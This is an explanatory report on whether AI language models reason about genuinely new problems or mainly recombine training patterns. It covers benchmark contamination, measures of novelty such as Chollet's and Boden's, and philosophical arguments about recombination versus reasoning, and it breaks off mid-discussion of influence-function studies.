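# Can AI models reason about new problems as well as they write code?

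## The claim and the background it needs

A language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve tasks. The best known are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. They can write working programs in any widely used programming language from a description in ordinary English. This report calls that ability code fluency. Few researchers still doubt that the models have it, but researchers disagree about what it shows. Some hold that the models can also reason about problems unlike anything in their training material. Reasoning here means reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow from one another, as in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Others hold that the models mostly recombine, joining and adapting patterns from the training material, and that recombination happens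 to work very well for software.

In its usual form, the sceptical claim is that AI models write code well but cannot cope with anything truly new. That runs together two statements which need separate evidence:

- (a) Models do worse on problems unlike their training data than on problems that resemble it.
- (b) Models' skill at code does not extend evenly to other kinds of work.

Part (a) compares familiar problems with unfamiliar ones, and it could be true within a single field. For example, a model might write the code for an online shop but fail to write a program of the same length for a machine nobody has written about. Part (b) compares one field with another.

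Either part can be true without the other. If developers had trained a model as heavily on law, accounting and plumbing as on software, it might be equally skilled in all four and still do much worse on unfamiliar problems in each. Then (a) would be true and (b) false. The reverse would hold for a model that handles new problems as well as old ones when it is given all the relevant information, but is poor at running a sales team because much of what a sales manager needs to know is never written down and the results take months to come in. We can therefore learn little about (a) from a poor result on office work unless the tasks were also unfamiliar, or about (b) from a brilliant result on an unfamiliar mathematical problem. Both parts are also matters of degree. "Worse" could mean a couple of percentage points or a complete collapse, and the practical consequences of the two are very different.

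### From predicting text to acting as an agent

Training begins with pre-training. Developers gather an enormous body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It then receives a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually followed. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to lower the average penalty.

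This penalty doesn't measure truth or logic directly, but they can affect it, because good prediction often requires more than knowing common phrases. To predict the last line of a worked sum, for example, a model must either calculate it correctly or have had the same sum in its training data. The output looks the same in both cases, and much of the dispute is about how to tell them apart.

A good part of the training text is code. In its 2024 technical report on the Llama 3 models, Meta put code at about 17% of the pre-training tokens, with another 25% for mathematics and reasoning. The developers of the leading closed models don't publish their proportions. Public code also comes with an unusual amount of explanation, including manuals, bug reports, tests, and long discussions of why something failed and what fixed it. Researchers use the term "training distribution" for the whole range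 of material a model learned from, and they call a task outside that range "out of distribution."

A model that has only been pre-trained continues whatever text it is given, so it may well respond to a question with more questions, as though it were completing an exam paper. Developers correct this with instruction training, in which they show the model many requests paired with good answers and then adjust it towards the kinds of answer that human raters prefer.

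Most recent models go through a further training stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts checkable tasks, whose answers a program can mark right or wrong, and the training makes attempts like the ones that pass more likely. Software and mathematics supply many such tasks, because code either passes its tests or fails, and a proof is either correct or not.

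This stage also shapes the chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. Quanta Magazine recounts that researchers found this prompting technique in 2022. When they showed a model some written-out reasoning, or simply asked it to think step by step, its answers to simple logic and mathematics problems improved. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first model whose training made it do this without being asked.

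Multiplying 47 by 36 shows why the extra text might help. A model that must answer at once has to find the product in a single stretch of computation. If it first writes that 47 times 30 is 1,410 and that 47 times 6 is 282, both numbers become part of the text it predicts from, and it only has to add them. Researchers disagree about whether models actually reach their answers through the steps they write. Outsiders also have limited means of checking, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models.

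Until about 2025, a programmer who used a model typically asked it for a short piece of code in a chat window and copied the output into a text editor. An agent is a model that acts over many steps using tools such as a file editor or a program interpreter, so the programmer no longer has to copy code by hand. The software that supplies those tools, along with memory and feedback, is called the agent's harness. For example, the model writes a request to open a file, and the harness opens it and adds the contents to the model's text. The model then writes a change, and the harness applies it and runs the tests. If the tests produce an error message, the harness adds it to the text and the model tries again.

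Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, gives a good example. A routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than text about the incident. Claude worked through the running jobs, tried one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag as the cause, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two to three days the company would normally have expected.

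It is unclear whether that problem was new. The particular fault may never have occurred before, but changing one thing at a time until the crash stops is a standard debugging method. The case is consistent with both reasoning and recombination, so even impressive anecdotes like this one do not settle much. Subbarao Kambhampati and Melanie Mitchell, two of the researchers whom Quanta Magazine interviewed, also point out that the strongest systems often work inside a harness, ordinary software that guides and verifies their output. When such a system succeeds, the result depends on both the model and the harness, so a fair comparison between two models has to use the same harness.

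### Benchmarks and contamination

To compare models without relying on anecdotes, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The standard example for software is SWE-bench, in which a model gets a real open-source codebase and a real bug report and has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to 100% that it can no longer separate them. This often happens a little below 100% because, as Anthropic notes, some questions are ambiguous or have no correct answer. SWE-bench scores rose from the low single digits to saturation in two years.

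How much a score means depends on what was in the model's training data. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or their solutions, in that data. It can happen without any dishonesty, because developers collect text from the public internet, including some test questions and answers that people have posted there. A benchmark such as SWE-bench is exposed by design, because open-source projects publish their fixes as well as their bugs. A model trained on a fix can pass by recalling it, and the score then overstates how well the model would do on a new bug.

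Test designers mainly keep questions out of a model's training data by writing them after its training cutoff or by keeping them secret. Both methods guard against exact copies better than against similar questions. A new question can still closely resemble many older ones, so a clean benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for testing part (a).

### Code fluency in late 2026

The clearest sign that models write code well is how much of it companies now leave to them. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) takes its headline, that Claude now writes 90% of its own code, from a disclosure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's application to list its shares on the stock market, dated 26 October. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the amended filing of 2 November,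 Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

The share has risen similarly at Google. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on 22 April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved the code (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). The share was 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

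Nobody has measured the share for the whole software industry. The closest figure comes from a survey by the company Sonar, also reported in EconoTimes, of 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do. They estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. "Significantly assisted" is a looser standard than "wrote", so the gap between the AI companies and everyone else was probably wider than the difference between the percentages.

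In June, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that engineers merged into its production codebase in May 2026. Its leaders were already giving a figure of 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code. The increase from 80% to 90% may therefore be due as much to the method of counting as to any change in Claude.

The multiples are even harder to reconcile. According to the June essay, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. One quarter later, the filing gives a factor of over 45. Either output grew more than fivefold in three months, or the two figures measure different things (a typical engineer versus an average, merged code versus contributed code), or some of both. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity,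 not quality.

The share of code written by AI also doesn't show who decided what the code should do. Anthropic says that people supply the goal and no longer need to supply the method. That is a lot to delegate, enough to put the models' code fluency beyond reasonable doubt. But it isn't direct evidence on part (a), because much everyday software closely resembles existing software.

### The main voices

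In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati describes what these models do as "approximate retrieval". He means that they rebuild likely text from patterns in their training data, which he distinguishes from working a problem out. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that the newer models work but worries that they may be right for the wrong reasons. François Chollet, who created the ARC series of visual puzzles, wants to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he considers high skill at any one task weak evidence of that efficiency. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, disagrees with Kambhampati. He told Quanta Magazine that a model that had solved an open problem in geometry "is reasoning like a human would".

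### Why the answer matters

Forecasts of AI research rely heavily on this claim. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic now expects it may imminently reach the threshold in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The company bases this expectation on internal estimates and on future models, not current ones. In August Claude led 26% of the company's research and development, up from none in February, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, with people supervising.

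How far we can project such figures depends on what AI research consists of. In Anthropic's view, most of it is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, while ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind current models, come years apart. If that is right, a model that writes code fluently and can keep trying indefinitely could do most of the work even if part (a) is true. Part (a) matters much more if progress depends mainly on the rare ideas. Anthropic concedes that people still choose which problems to work on, and that it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce that kind of judgement.

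Part (b) matters because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If writing code is half of a research project and becomes 45 times faster, the whole project runs not quite twice as fast. If code is nine tenths of the project, the whole runs about eight times as fast. A forecaster therefore needs to know what share of the work is code, as well as how good the models are at it. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at the company.

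The answer also affects how far anyone can trust a test score outside the test. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data on the automation of AI research, which consist mainly of capability benchmarks, may not reflect how much automation actually takes place. Buyers of AI models face a similar problem. A hospital that chooses a model for its results on published medical cases is assuming that whatever produced the right answers there will also work on its own patients, including those who resemble no published case. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust the system. She allows that this matters less where someone can check each result, as with Google's protein-structure program AlphaFold, which scientists use even though nobody fully understands how it works. A failed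 test often exposes wrong code within minutes, but a wrong forecast or diagnosis can take years to discover, and until then the score may be the only evidence the user has.

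## What makes a problem new

To test part (a), researchers need to know which problems are familiar to a model. A problem is new to a model if the model cannot solve it by recalling, or lightly adapting, something in its training data. "Lightly" is hard to define because novelty is a matter of degree. A model trained on thousands of sorting programs needs to adapt them very little to sort a list of numbers in Python, but much more to sort it in a newly invented language. Novelty also depends on the model, since a problem that is new to one model may be familiar to its successor.

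A problem can be new because its numbers, notation or rules are unfamiliar, because it combines known steps in an unfamiliar way, or because nobody has answered it before. Sorting a list shows how much these kinds of newness differ.

### Five ways to make sorting unfamiliar

Suppose a user asks for a Python program to sort 5, 2, 9 and 4. That exact list may not appear in the training data, but the same program works for any numbers, and Python has a built-in command for sorting. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) remarks that a sorting algorithm proved correct does not "generalise" to new lists, because nobody doubted that it would work on them. New numbers test a model only if it has to carry out the procedure in its chain of thought, without running a program.

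Now the user adds some unusual constraints. Multiples of seven must stay where they are, and the remaining places must be filled with the other even numbers in rising order, then the other odd numbers in falling order. The list 9, 4, 7, 2, 5 becomes 2, 4, 7, 9, 5. Perhaps nobody has asked for this before, but many programs set some items aside, sort by an unusual rule, or put items back into particular places. The only new work is to combine these steps correctly.

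Writing the same sorting task in Brainfuck takes more work, but the idea behind the solution doesn't change. Brainfuck is a programming language with only eight one-character commands, including ones that move along a row of memory cells and add or subtract one. It has no lists, no variable names and no command for comparing two numbers. To find the larger of two numbers, a programmer can subtract one from each in turn until one of them reaches zero. This destroys both numbers, so the program must copy them first. An agent can avoid some of this work by using a more familiar language. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), the strongest agents tested often wrote a Python program that produced the Brainfuck for them. How unfamiliar a task is can therefore depend on the model's tools as well as its training.

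A problem can also be new because its rules are. Suppose a user invents a programming language today and describes it in the request. The language stores numbers in a ring and has two commands. One turns the ring by one place, and the other compares the two numbers at the front and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. No training data can contain a program in this language. But a model that understands the new rules may notice that they allow an old idea, bubble sort, which is taught in introductory programming courses. To sort four numbers, the program compares and turns three times, then turns once more without comparing, so that the last number is never compared with the first. It runs this cycle three times. The task would be much harder if the user withheld the description and the model had to discover what each command did by trying it, as players must in the games of ARC Prize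 Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Finally, the user asks for a faster sorting method than any known. Part of the task is to work out where such a method could still exist. Five items can be arranged in 120 orders, and six yes-or-no comparisons can distinguish only 2⁶ = 64 of them, so no method that relies on comparisons alone can always sort five items in six comparisons. A model can look for savings that this proof doesn't rule out, or it can look for a method that doesn't use comparisons. If all the numbers are whole numbers between 1 and 100, a program can count how many there are of each and write them out in order without comparing any two. Programmers have known this trick for decades, so a method faster than any known would need a new one.

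### New to the model and new to humanity

Whether a question is unanswered depends on what people know, while the other kinds of newness depend on what the model has encountered. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden makes the same distinction for ideas in general in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009). An idea is P-creative (psychologically creative) if it is new to whoever has it. It is also H-creative (historically creative) if nobody has had it before. A student who works out the counting trick unaided has a P-creative idea that is not H-creative. Boden thinks P-creativity is what needs explaining, because the student's thinking does not depend on whether somebody else had the idea first.

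A problem can also have a new answer but a familiar method. Nobody has worked out the product of two fifty-digit numbers chosen at random a minute ago, so the answer is new to humanity, but children learn the method at school. (Boden would not call the answer creative, since she also requires that an idea be valuable.) When a model settles an open conjecture, we can be fairly sure that it did not find the answer in its training data, unless an overlooked paper already contained it, but this alone doesn't show that the method was new.

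### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet grades systems by how far they can generalise beyond what they were prepared for. The lowest level is no generalisation, as with a program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in unseen photographs. Broad generalisation means handling a wide category of tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. A household robot that could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen would qualify. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, Chollet knew of no examples except living things.

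Chollet also separates what is new to a system from what is new to its developers. If developers expect a certain kind of puzzle and build in a method for it, the system may solve puzzles it has never met without adapting. He therefore cares most about "developer-aware" generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered.

On this basis he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In simplified form, each task contributes

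*value* × *skill* × *generalisation difficulty* / (*priors* + *experience*)

and a system's intelligence is its average contribution over a stated range of tasks. The terms have the following meanings:

- *Skill* is the level of performance the system reaches, and *value* is a weight that makes skill at different tasks comparable.
- *Generalisation difficulty* runs from 0 to 1. Take the shortest program that does best on the training examples, and ask how much one would have to add to turn it into a program that solves the real task. The difficulty is the length of that addition as a share of the shortest full solution. It is 0 if the program for the training examples already works.
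- *Priors* are the share of the solution that the system contains before it begins to learn the task.
- *Experience* is the relevant new information the system receives while learning, on the same scale. Irrelevant information doesn't count, so a system pays nothing for reading cookery books before a sorting task.

Suppose two systems reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with value 1 and difficulty 0.5. If priors and experience come to 0.3 for the first system and 0.9 for the second, their contributions are 1.5 and 0.5. The first system's is three times as high because it needed a third as much priors and experience to reach the same skill. Chollet divides by priors and experience because developers can reach almost any level of skill by adding enough built-in knowledge or training data. A model gets little credit for sorting in Python, because its training data contains the solution many times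 over.

The formula is more useful as a way of thinking than as a measuring tool, because no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program for a task, and outsiders don't know what a closed model was trained on. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, uses a rough substitute when it designs games. Its designers treat two games as too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. This standard is lenient. If the shortest solutions to two games are 200 lines each and have 160 lines in common, a joint program needs 240 lines. That is only 40% shorter than 400, so the games count as distinct even though their solutions share four fifths of their code.

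There is also disagreement about what the formula measures. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that all of intelligence reduces to it. More important for part (a), efficiency is different from performance on new problems. A model that needed the entire internet to become good at unfamiliar problems would score low on Chollet's measure but still be good at them. His work helps define how new a problem is, but a low score on his measure doesn't mean that a model must fail at new problems.

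### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Chollet's formula treats novelty as an amount. Boden instead distinguishes three processes by which new ideas arise.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. It requires a large store of ideas, many links between them, and a way to discard worthless combinations, since nearly all of them are worthless. Sorting with odd constraints is a modest example. In 2009 Boden thought this kind of creativity was the hardest for computers, because they lacked the ordinary knowledge that makes a combination apt. Understanding why Shakespeare's sleep "knits up the ravelled sleeve of care", for example, requires knowing about mending as well as worry. Pre-training has since given language models an enormous store of such knowledge, so her ranking probably no longer holds. Discarding the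 bad combinations is still a problem, though a smaller one in some fields than in others. The National Humanities Center essay *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010) notes that scientific criteria of value are often clear enough for a program to apply, but aesthetic criteria rarely are.

Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, and finds things that the rules of that style allow but nobody has yet produced. New sonnets and new chess openings are examples. A model would need to have learned the rules well enough to apply them far from the examples it has seen. Writing a sorting program in Brainfuck is exploratory. Boden says that even highly original artists and scientists do mostly exploratory work.

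Transformational creativity changes the space itself. Chemists once assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which meant benzene could not be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped this assumption and opened up a new branch of chemistry. Giving up comparisons to sort by counting is a small example. To do this, a model would have to identify a rule that everyone takes for granted, change it, and recognise that the result is worth having, even though the old standards may not apply to it.

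The boundary between exploring and transforming is not firm. In a comment beneath the 2010 essay, the computer scientist Alan Bundy gives the example of rugby, where players explore the game within its rules and the governing body transforms it by changing them. But the governing body is also exploring a larger space of possible rules that keep the game safe and watchable. Boden had answered a similar argument by saying that exploration leaves the initial rules of a space alone, while transformation alters some of them. She conceded that even a trivial rule change makes something new possible, and that one has to judge which changes are fundamental. Anyone who builds a test on her categories has to make the same judgement, including Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), who used them for mathematics in *OMEGA*. One of their "transformative" problems requires counting all the possibilities and subtracting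 the unwanted ones. That is a change of approach for a model trained only to list cases, but routine for anyone who has studied combinatorics.

### Estimating novelty from outside

All these definitions depend on what a model has already seen, but the developers of closed models do not let outsiders inspect the training data. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) states that claims about such models have to rest on publicly observable proxies. Each common proxy has a different weakness.

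The simplest proxy for whether a problem is new to a model is its release date, but the model's training data may contain a recent problem in different wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how often this happens in Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They searched all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data for "semantic duplicates", items that look different from a test question but teach enough to solve it. They found at least one for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Standard filters, used together, removed only about 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and under 1% of those for MBPP.

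Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether such duplicates affect scores. When they trained models on data in which 4 items in 10,000 were artificial duplicates of questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy on other MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. They had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so the experiment doesn't show whether duplicates have affected MuSR scores in practice.

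Tests in obscure programming languages use rarity as a proxy for newness. Sharma and Chopra counted the projects labeled with each language on GitHub, the main public site for code. Python had 684,596, Brainfuck 2,028 and Shakespeare, whose programs read like plays, only 11. But 2,028 is small only compared with Python's total, and the count leaves out manuals, tutorials and forum posts. Sharma and Chopra add that developers have no commercial reason to train models on such languages. A popular benchmark might give them one. The more serious problem is that the languages are rare partly because their inventors made them hard to use. If a model does badly in Brainfuck, the cause may be that it has seen little Brainfuck or that Brainfuck is hard to write in, and the GitHub count isn't enough to tell which.

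Keeping a test set hidden doesn't stop developers from training models on similar questions. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how a developer could do this with its puzzles. A model invents puzzles like the public ones, solves them and checks the answers. The developer then trains it on the successful reasoning and repeats the process, possibly for millions of puzzles. The hidden puzzles are then new only as further examples of a familiar kind. The foundation believes something like this has happened with its first two test series, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 correctly treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, though the prompt mentioned neither the test nor its colour code. This shows that the model had been exposed to ARC material. It is weaker evidence of training on millions of imitations, because the model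 could have learned the colour code from the original puzzles, which had been public since 2019.

Random generation avoids the human tendency to write problems that resemble existing ones, such as textbook cases. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, drew at random from a class of very simple machines. Each has three internal states, reads a string of letters, changes state at every letter and finally accepts or rejects the string. The model is given examples and has to infer the pattern. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that only 78,786 such machines exist, so they can't guarantee that a given one was absent from the training data. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) uses a similar method and adds a manual check, which found none of its randomly built problems in public problem collections, textbooks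 or online courses, though no manual search can cover all of a model's training data. And although a particular random machine may be new, the type is familiar, because courses on the theory of computation cover it.

Some researchers test directly whether a model has seen a problem before. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of the words of well-known riddles and asked them to complete the rest. All nine completed the one that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears", which is strong evidence that they had seen it. Failure to complete a riddle is much weaker evidence that it is new, because a model may have learned the trick from a paraphrase without memorizing the words. Controlling the training data is the only way to be nearly certain that a problem is new. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on machine-written children's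 stories, which should contain practically no spelling mistakes, and then introduced typing errors, which were therefore new to the model. However, a small model trained on children's stories may behave quite differently from Claude or GPT.

### Is anything ever new?

Even with a very large training set, some problems will be out of distribution. A machine like those of Gupta and colleagues, but with ten states and three letters, has 30 moves to specify and ten possible destinations for each, which gives 10³⁰ combinations. Many differ only in how the states are labelled, but discounting those still leaves more than 10²³. A training set of a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) tokens must therefore lack almost all such machines. This rules out the literal claim that nothing is out of distribution given enough training data. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, starts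 from a version of that claim, which is that once a model has learned from the open world, the line between familiar and unfamiliar becomes ill-defined and depends on the model.

A model may not need to have seen every machine if it has learned a method that works for all of them, just as a correct sorting program works for all lists. But calling those machines "in distribution" for that reason changes the term's meaning from "resembling the training data" to "solvable with what the model has learned". Every success would then count as familiar by definition, and no result could show that a model had solved a new problem. To avoid this, researchers have to define what counts as new before they see the score. The objection is right, though, that the range of familiar problems grows with each generation of models, so a problem that was new in 2024 may not be new now.

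The opposite objection is that no problem is wholly new to people either. In *How to Solve It*, his classic guide to mathematical problem-solving, Polya lists "Have you seen it before?" among the first questions to ask when devising a plan. Even infants have some knowledge to start from. Drawing on developmental psychology, Chollet lists what he calls Core Knowledge, which includes the expectation that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals, along with a basic sense of number and space. If a problem counted as new only when the solver had no relevant background, nobody would ever have solved a new one.

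This is a good reason to reject absolute novelty as a standard, but novelty can still be a matter of degree. It also makes models harder to compare with people, because the comparison has to account for what both already know. Chollet's answer was to build puzzles that need only Core Knowledge, so that neither people's schooling nor models' reading gives an advantage. Programming languages don't allow such a clean comparison, because a programmer who learns to sort in Brainfuck in an afternoon already understands loops and memory and knows several ways to sort, as does a language model. If neither has practised Brainfuck and both have the manual and an interpreter, a difference in their results is some evidence of how well each adapts. If the model has only the manual and one attempt, while the programmer can run and correct the program repeatedly, the difference may be due more to the conditions.

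## Whether recombining patterns differs from reasoning

Suppose a model solves a problem that is new by every standard in the previous section. A sceptic can accept the result and still deny that the model reasoned. The argument usually runs as follows:

1. Developers train language models to reproduce patterns in text.
2. A system trained in this way can only recombine those patterns.
3. Recombining patterns is not reasoning.
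4. Therefore, language models do not reason about new problems.

The conclusion is about how models reach their answers, not whether the answers are right. To predict failure, as in part (a), a sceptic must also claim that recombination works less well the further a problem is from the training data. The argument also works only if "recombine" means the same thing in the second and third premises, and it is doubtful that it can.

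### The three premises

The premise about training fits pre-training well, because a model is penalised there only for how badly it predicts existing text. It fits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards less well, because a program checks the final answer and the model gains nothing by sounding like its sources. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to solve problems by reinforcement learning alone. The model tended to mix English and Chinese in its chains of thought, which few human authors do. In the early rounds, as a sceptic could point out, this training only strengthens attempts the model already makes, and those attempts come from pre-trained patterns. In later rounds the model builds on its own successful attempts, so the premise describes it less well by the end of training.

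The second premise infers what the trained system does from what training rewards. The best objection is that training penalises wrong predictions but doesn't specify how the network produces right ones. The simplest form of recombination would be to store questions with their answers and look them up, but models don't have enough storage for this to explain all their right answers. There are 9 × 10⁹ ten-digit numbers, so there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of them to multiply. A model with a trillion internal numbers of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and a table with just one bit per product would need about five million times as many. A model that gets most randomly chosen products right must therefore be working them out somehow.

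Sceptics reply that working out answers may still be recombination. A child who knows the times table and the rules for carrying can multiply any two ten-digit numbers by recalling 100 single-digit products and combining them in the order the method prescribes.

This reply defends the second premise but weakens the third. If "recombination" includes what the child does, it can be reasoning, just as a mathematician reasons by joining known theorems according to known rules. If it means only splicing together remembered answers, it isn't reasoning, but models can do more than that. The sceptic needs a single meaning that covers everything models do but excludes what the child does.

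The best candidate for a difference is what guides the combination. A child doing addition carries a 1 because the digits require it, while a weaker system might write whatever usually comes next in similar text. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly ask whether the prompt and the intermediate text lead to the solution in some logical way. The two systems may write the same digits on easy sums, so to tell them apart, researchers have to find problems on which they would differ or look at the process itself.

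### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that behaviour alone can never show whether a system is intelligent. He imagined a judge who exchanges typed messages with a machine for an hour. Programmers have already listed every possible hour-long conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. After each message from the judge, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. The machine responds sensibly to anything the judge types, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence on display is the programmers'.

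Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. He doesn't require that processing to resemble ours, and would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently. But he excludes performance that merely echoes someone else's intelligence. In his example, a man plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. A model that reproduces a memorised solution is doing much the same thing.

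Block argues that the conversation machine only has to be logically possible, because he is challenging a definition of intelligence. He is replying to the objection that nobody could build it. He starts from a figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and allows about 100 sentences in an hour-long conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

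The reply works against a definition, but real models have to fit on real hardware, so good answers to enough unforeseen questions rule out a lookup table. Behaviour is therefore strong evidence about process once we know roughly how much a system can store. Block would point out that anyone who argues this way has already accepted his main thesis, since a limit on storage is a condition on what happens inside. He also saw that other designs could be unintelligent. To match an ordinary, easily distracted person, he suggests a hybrid with a fairly small number of stored conversations and a "bag of tricks", which the storage argument doesn't rule out.

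### Partial rules

Researchers have found something similar inside language models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models, including Meta's Llama 3, answer short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and checked whether the answer changed. This identified a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for most of the model's performance on these problems. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the circuit accounted for 96% of that performance by their measure.

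Within the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues found many neurons that each follow a simple rule, rather than a general method for subtraction or a table of answers. One neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes all the numbers in that range slightly more likely. Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that there are two other rules. One favours answers ending in 8, because the last digits of the two numbers are 6 and 8. Together with the range rule, it favours 158, 168 and 178. The other uses remainders after division by three, and only 158 fits all three rules. No single rule performs the subtraction, but they all support the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules that people can recognise.

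Such a collection of rules can solve sums the model has never seen, which a lookup table cannot do. Unlike the method taught in school, it is not guaranteed to work on every sum. It may fail where few of its rules apply or where several of them favour the same wrong answer. A sceptic who says that models recombine patterns could mean this. That description would be accurate, and a model that fits it could still solve many new problems.

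The experiment covers only sums the models answered in a single step, with numbers up to about 1,000. When a model writes a chain of thought, it can use partial rules for each small step and rely on the text to keep the steps in order. The whole process could then follow the school method even though no single step does.

### Systematicity

The worry about gaps is much older than language models. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised it against the neural networks of their day. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, a property of thought they called systematicity. In their view, people have it because thoughts consist of parts, and the mind applies rules to how they fit together. A network that merely learns associations might acquire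 one of the two thoughts without the other. If a network were systematic, they argued, it would just be a new way of building a machine that manipulates symbols.

One reply came from Paul Smolensky, who showed how a network can represent structure without separate symbols. It can combine a list of numbers standing for John with another standing for the role of lover, do the same for the girl and the role of beloved, and add the results. Swapping the roles gives a different total. A later reply is that networks can learn to be systematic. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on many small invented languages, and it then combined words in new languages about as systematically as people did.

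Others have replied that people are less systematic than the argument assumes. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) cite Peter Wason's 1968 finding that people often fail to apply a logical rule in an abstract puzzle but succeed when the same puzzle is about a familiar social rule. If people can reason despite such lapses, similar lapses in models don't show that models can't.

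None of these replies refutes the most careful version of the 1988 argument, that nothing in a neural network's design guarantees systematicity. A model may be systematic on one family of problems but not on another, so researchers have to test each family separately.

### Which training documents matter

If models retrieved stored answers, the training documents containing those answers should influence their output most. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a given document carried less weight in training. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, then ranked five million training documents by their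 influence on each answer.

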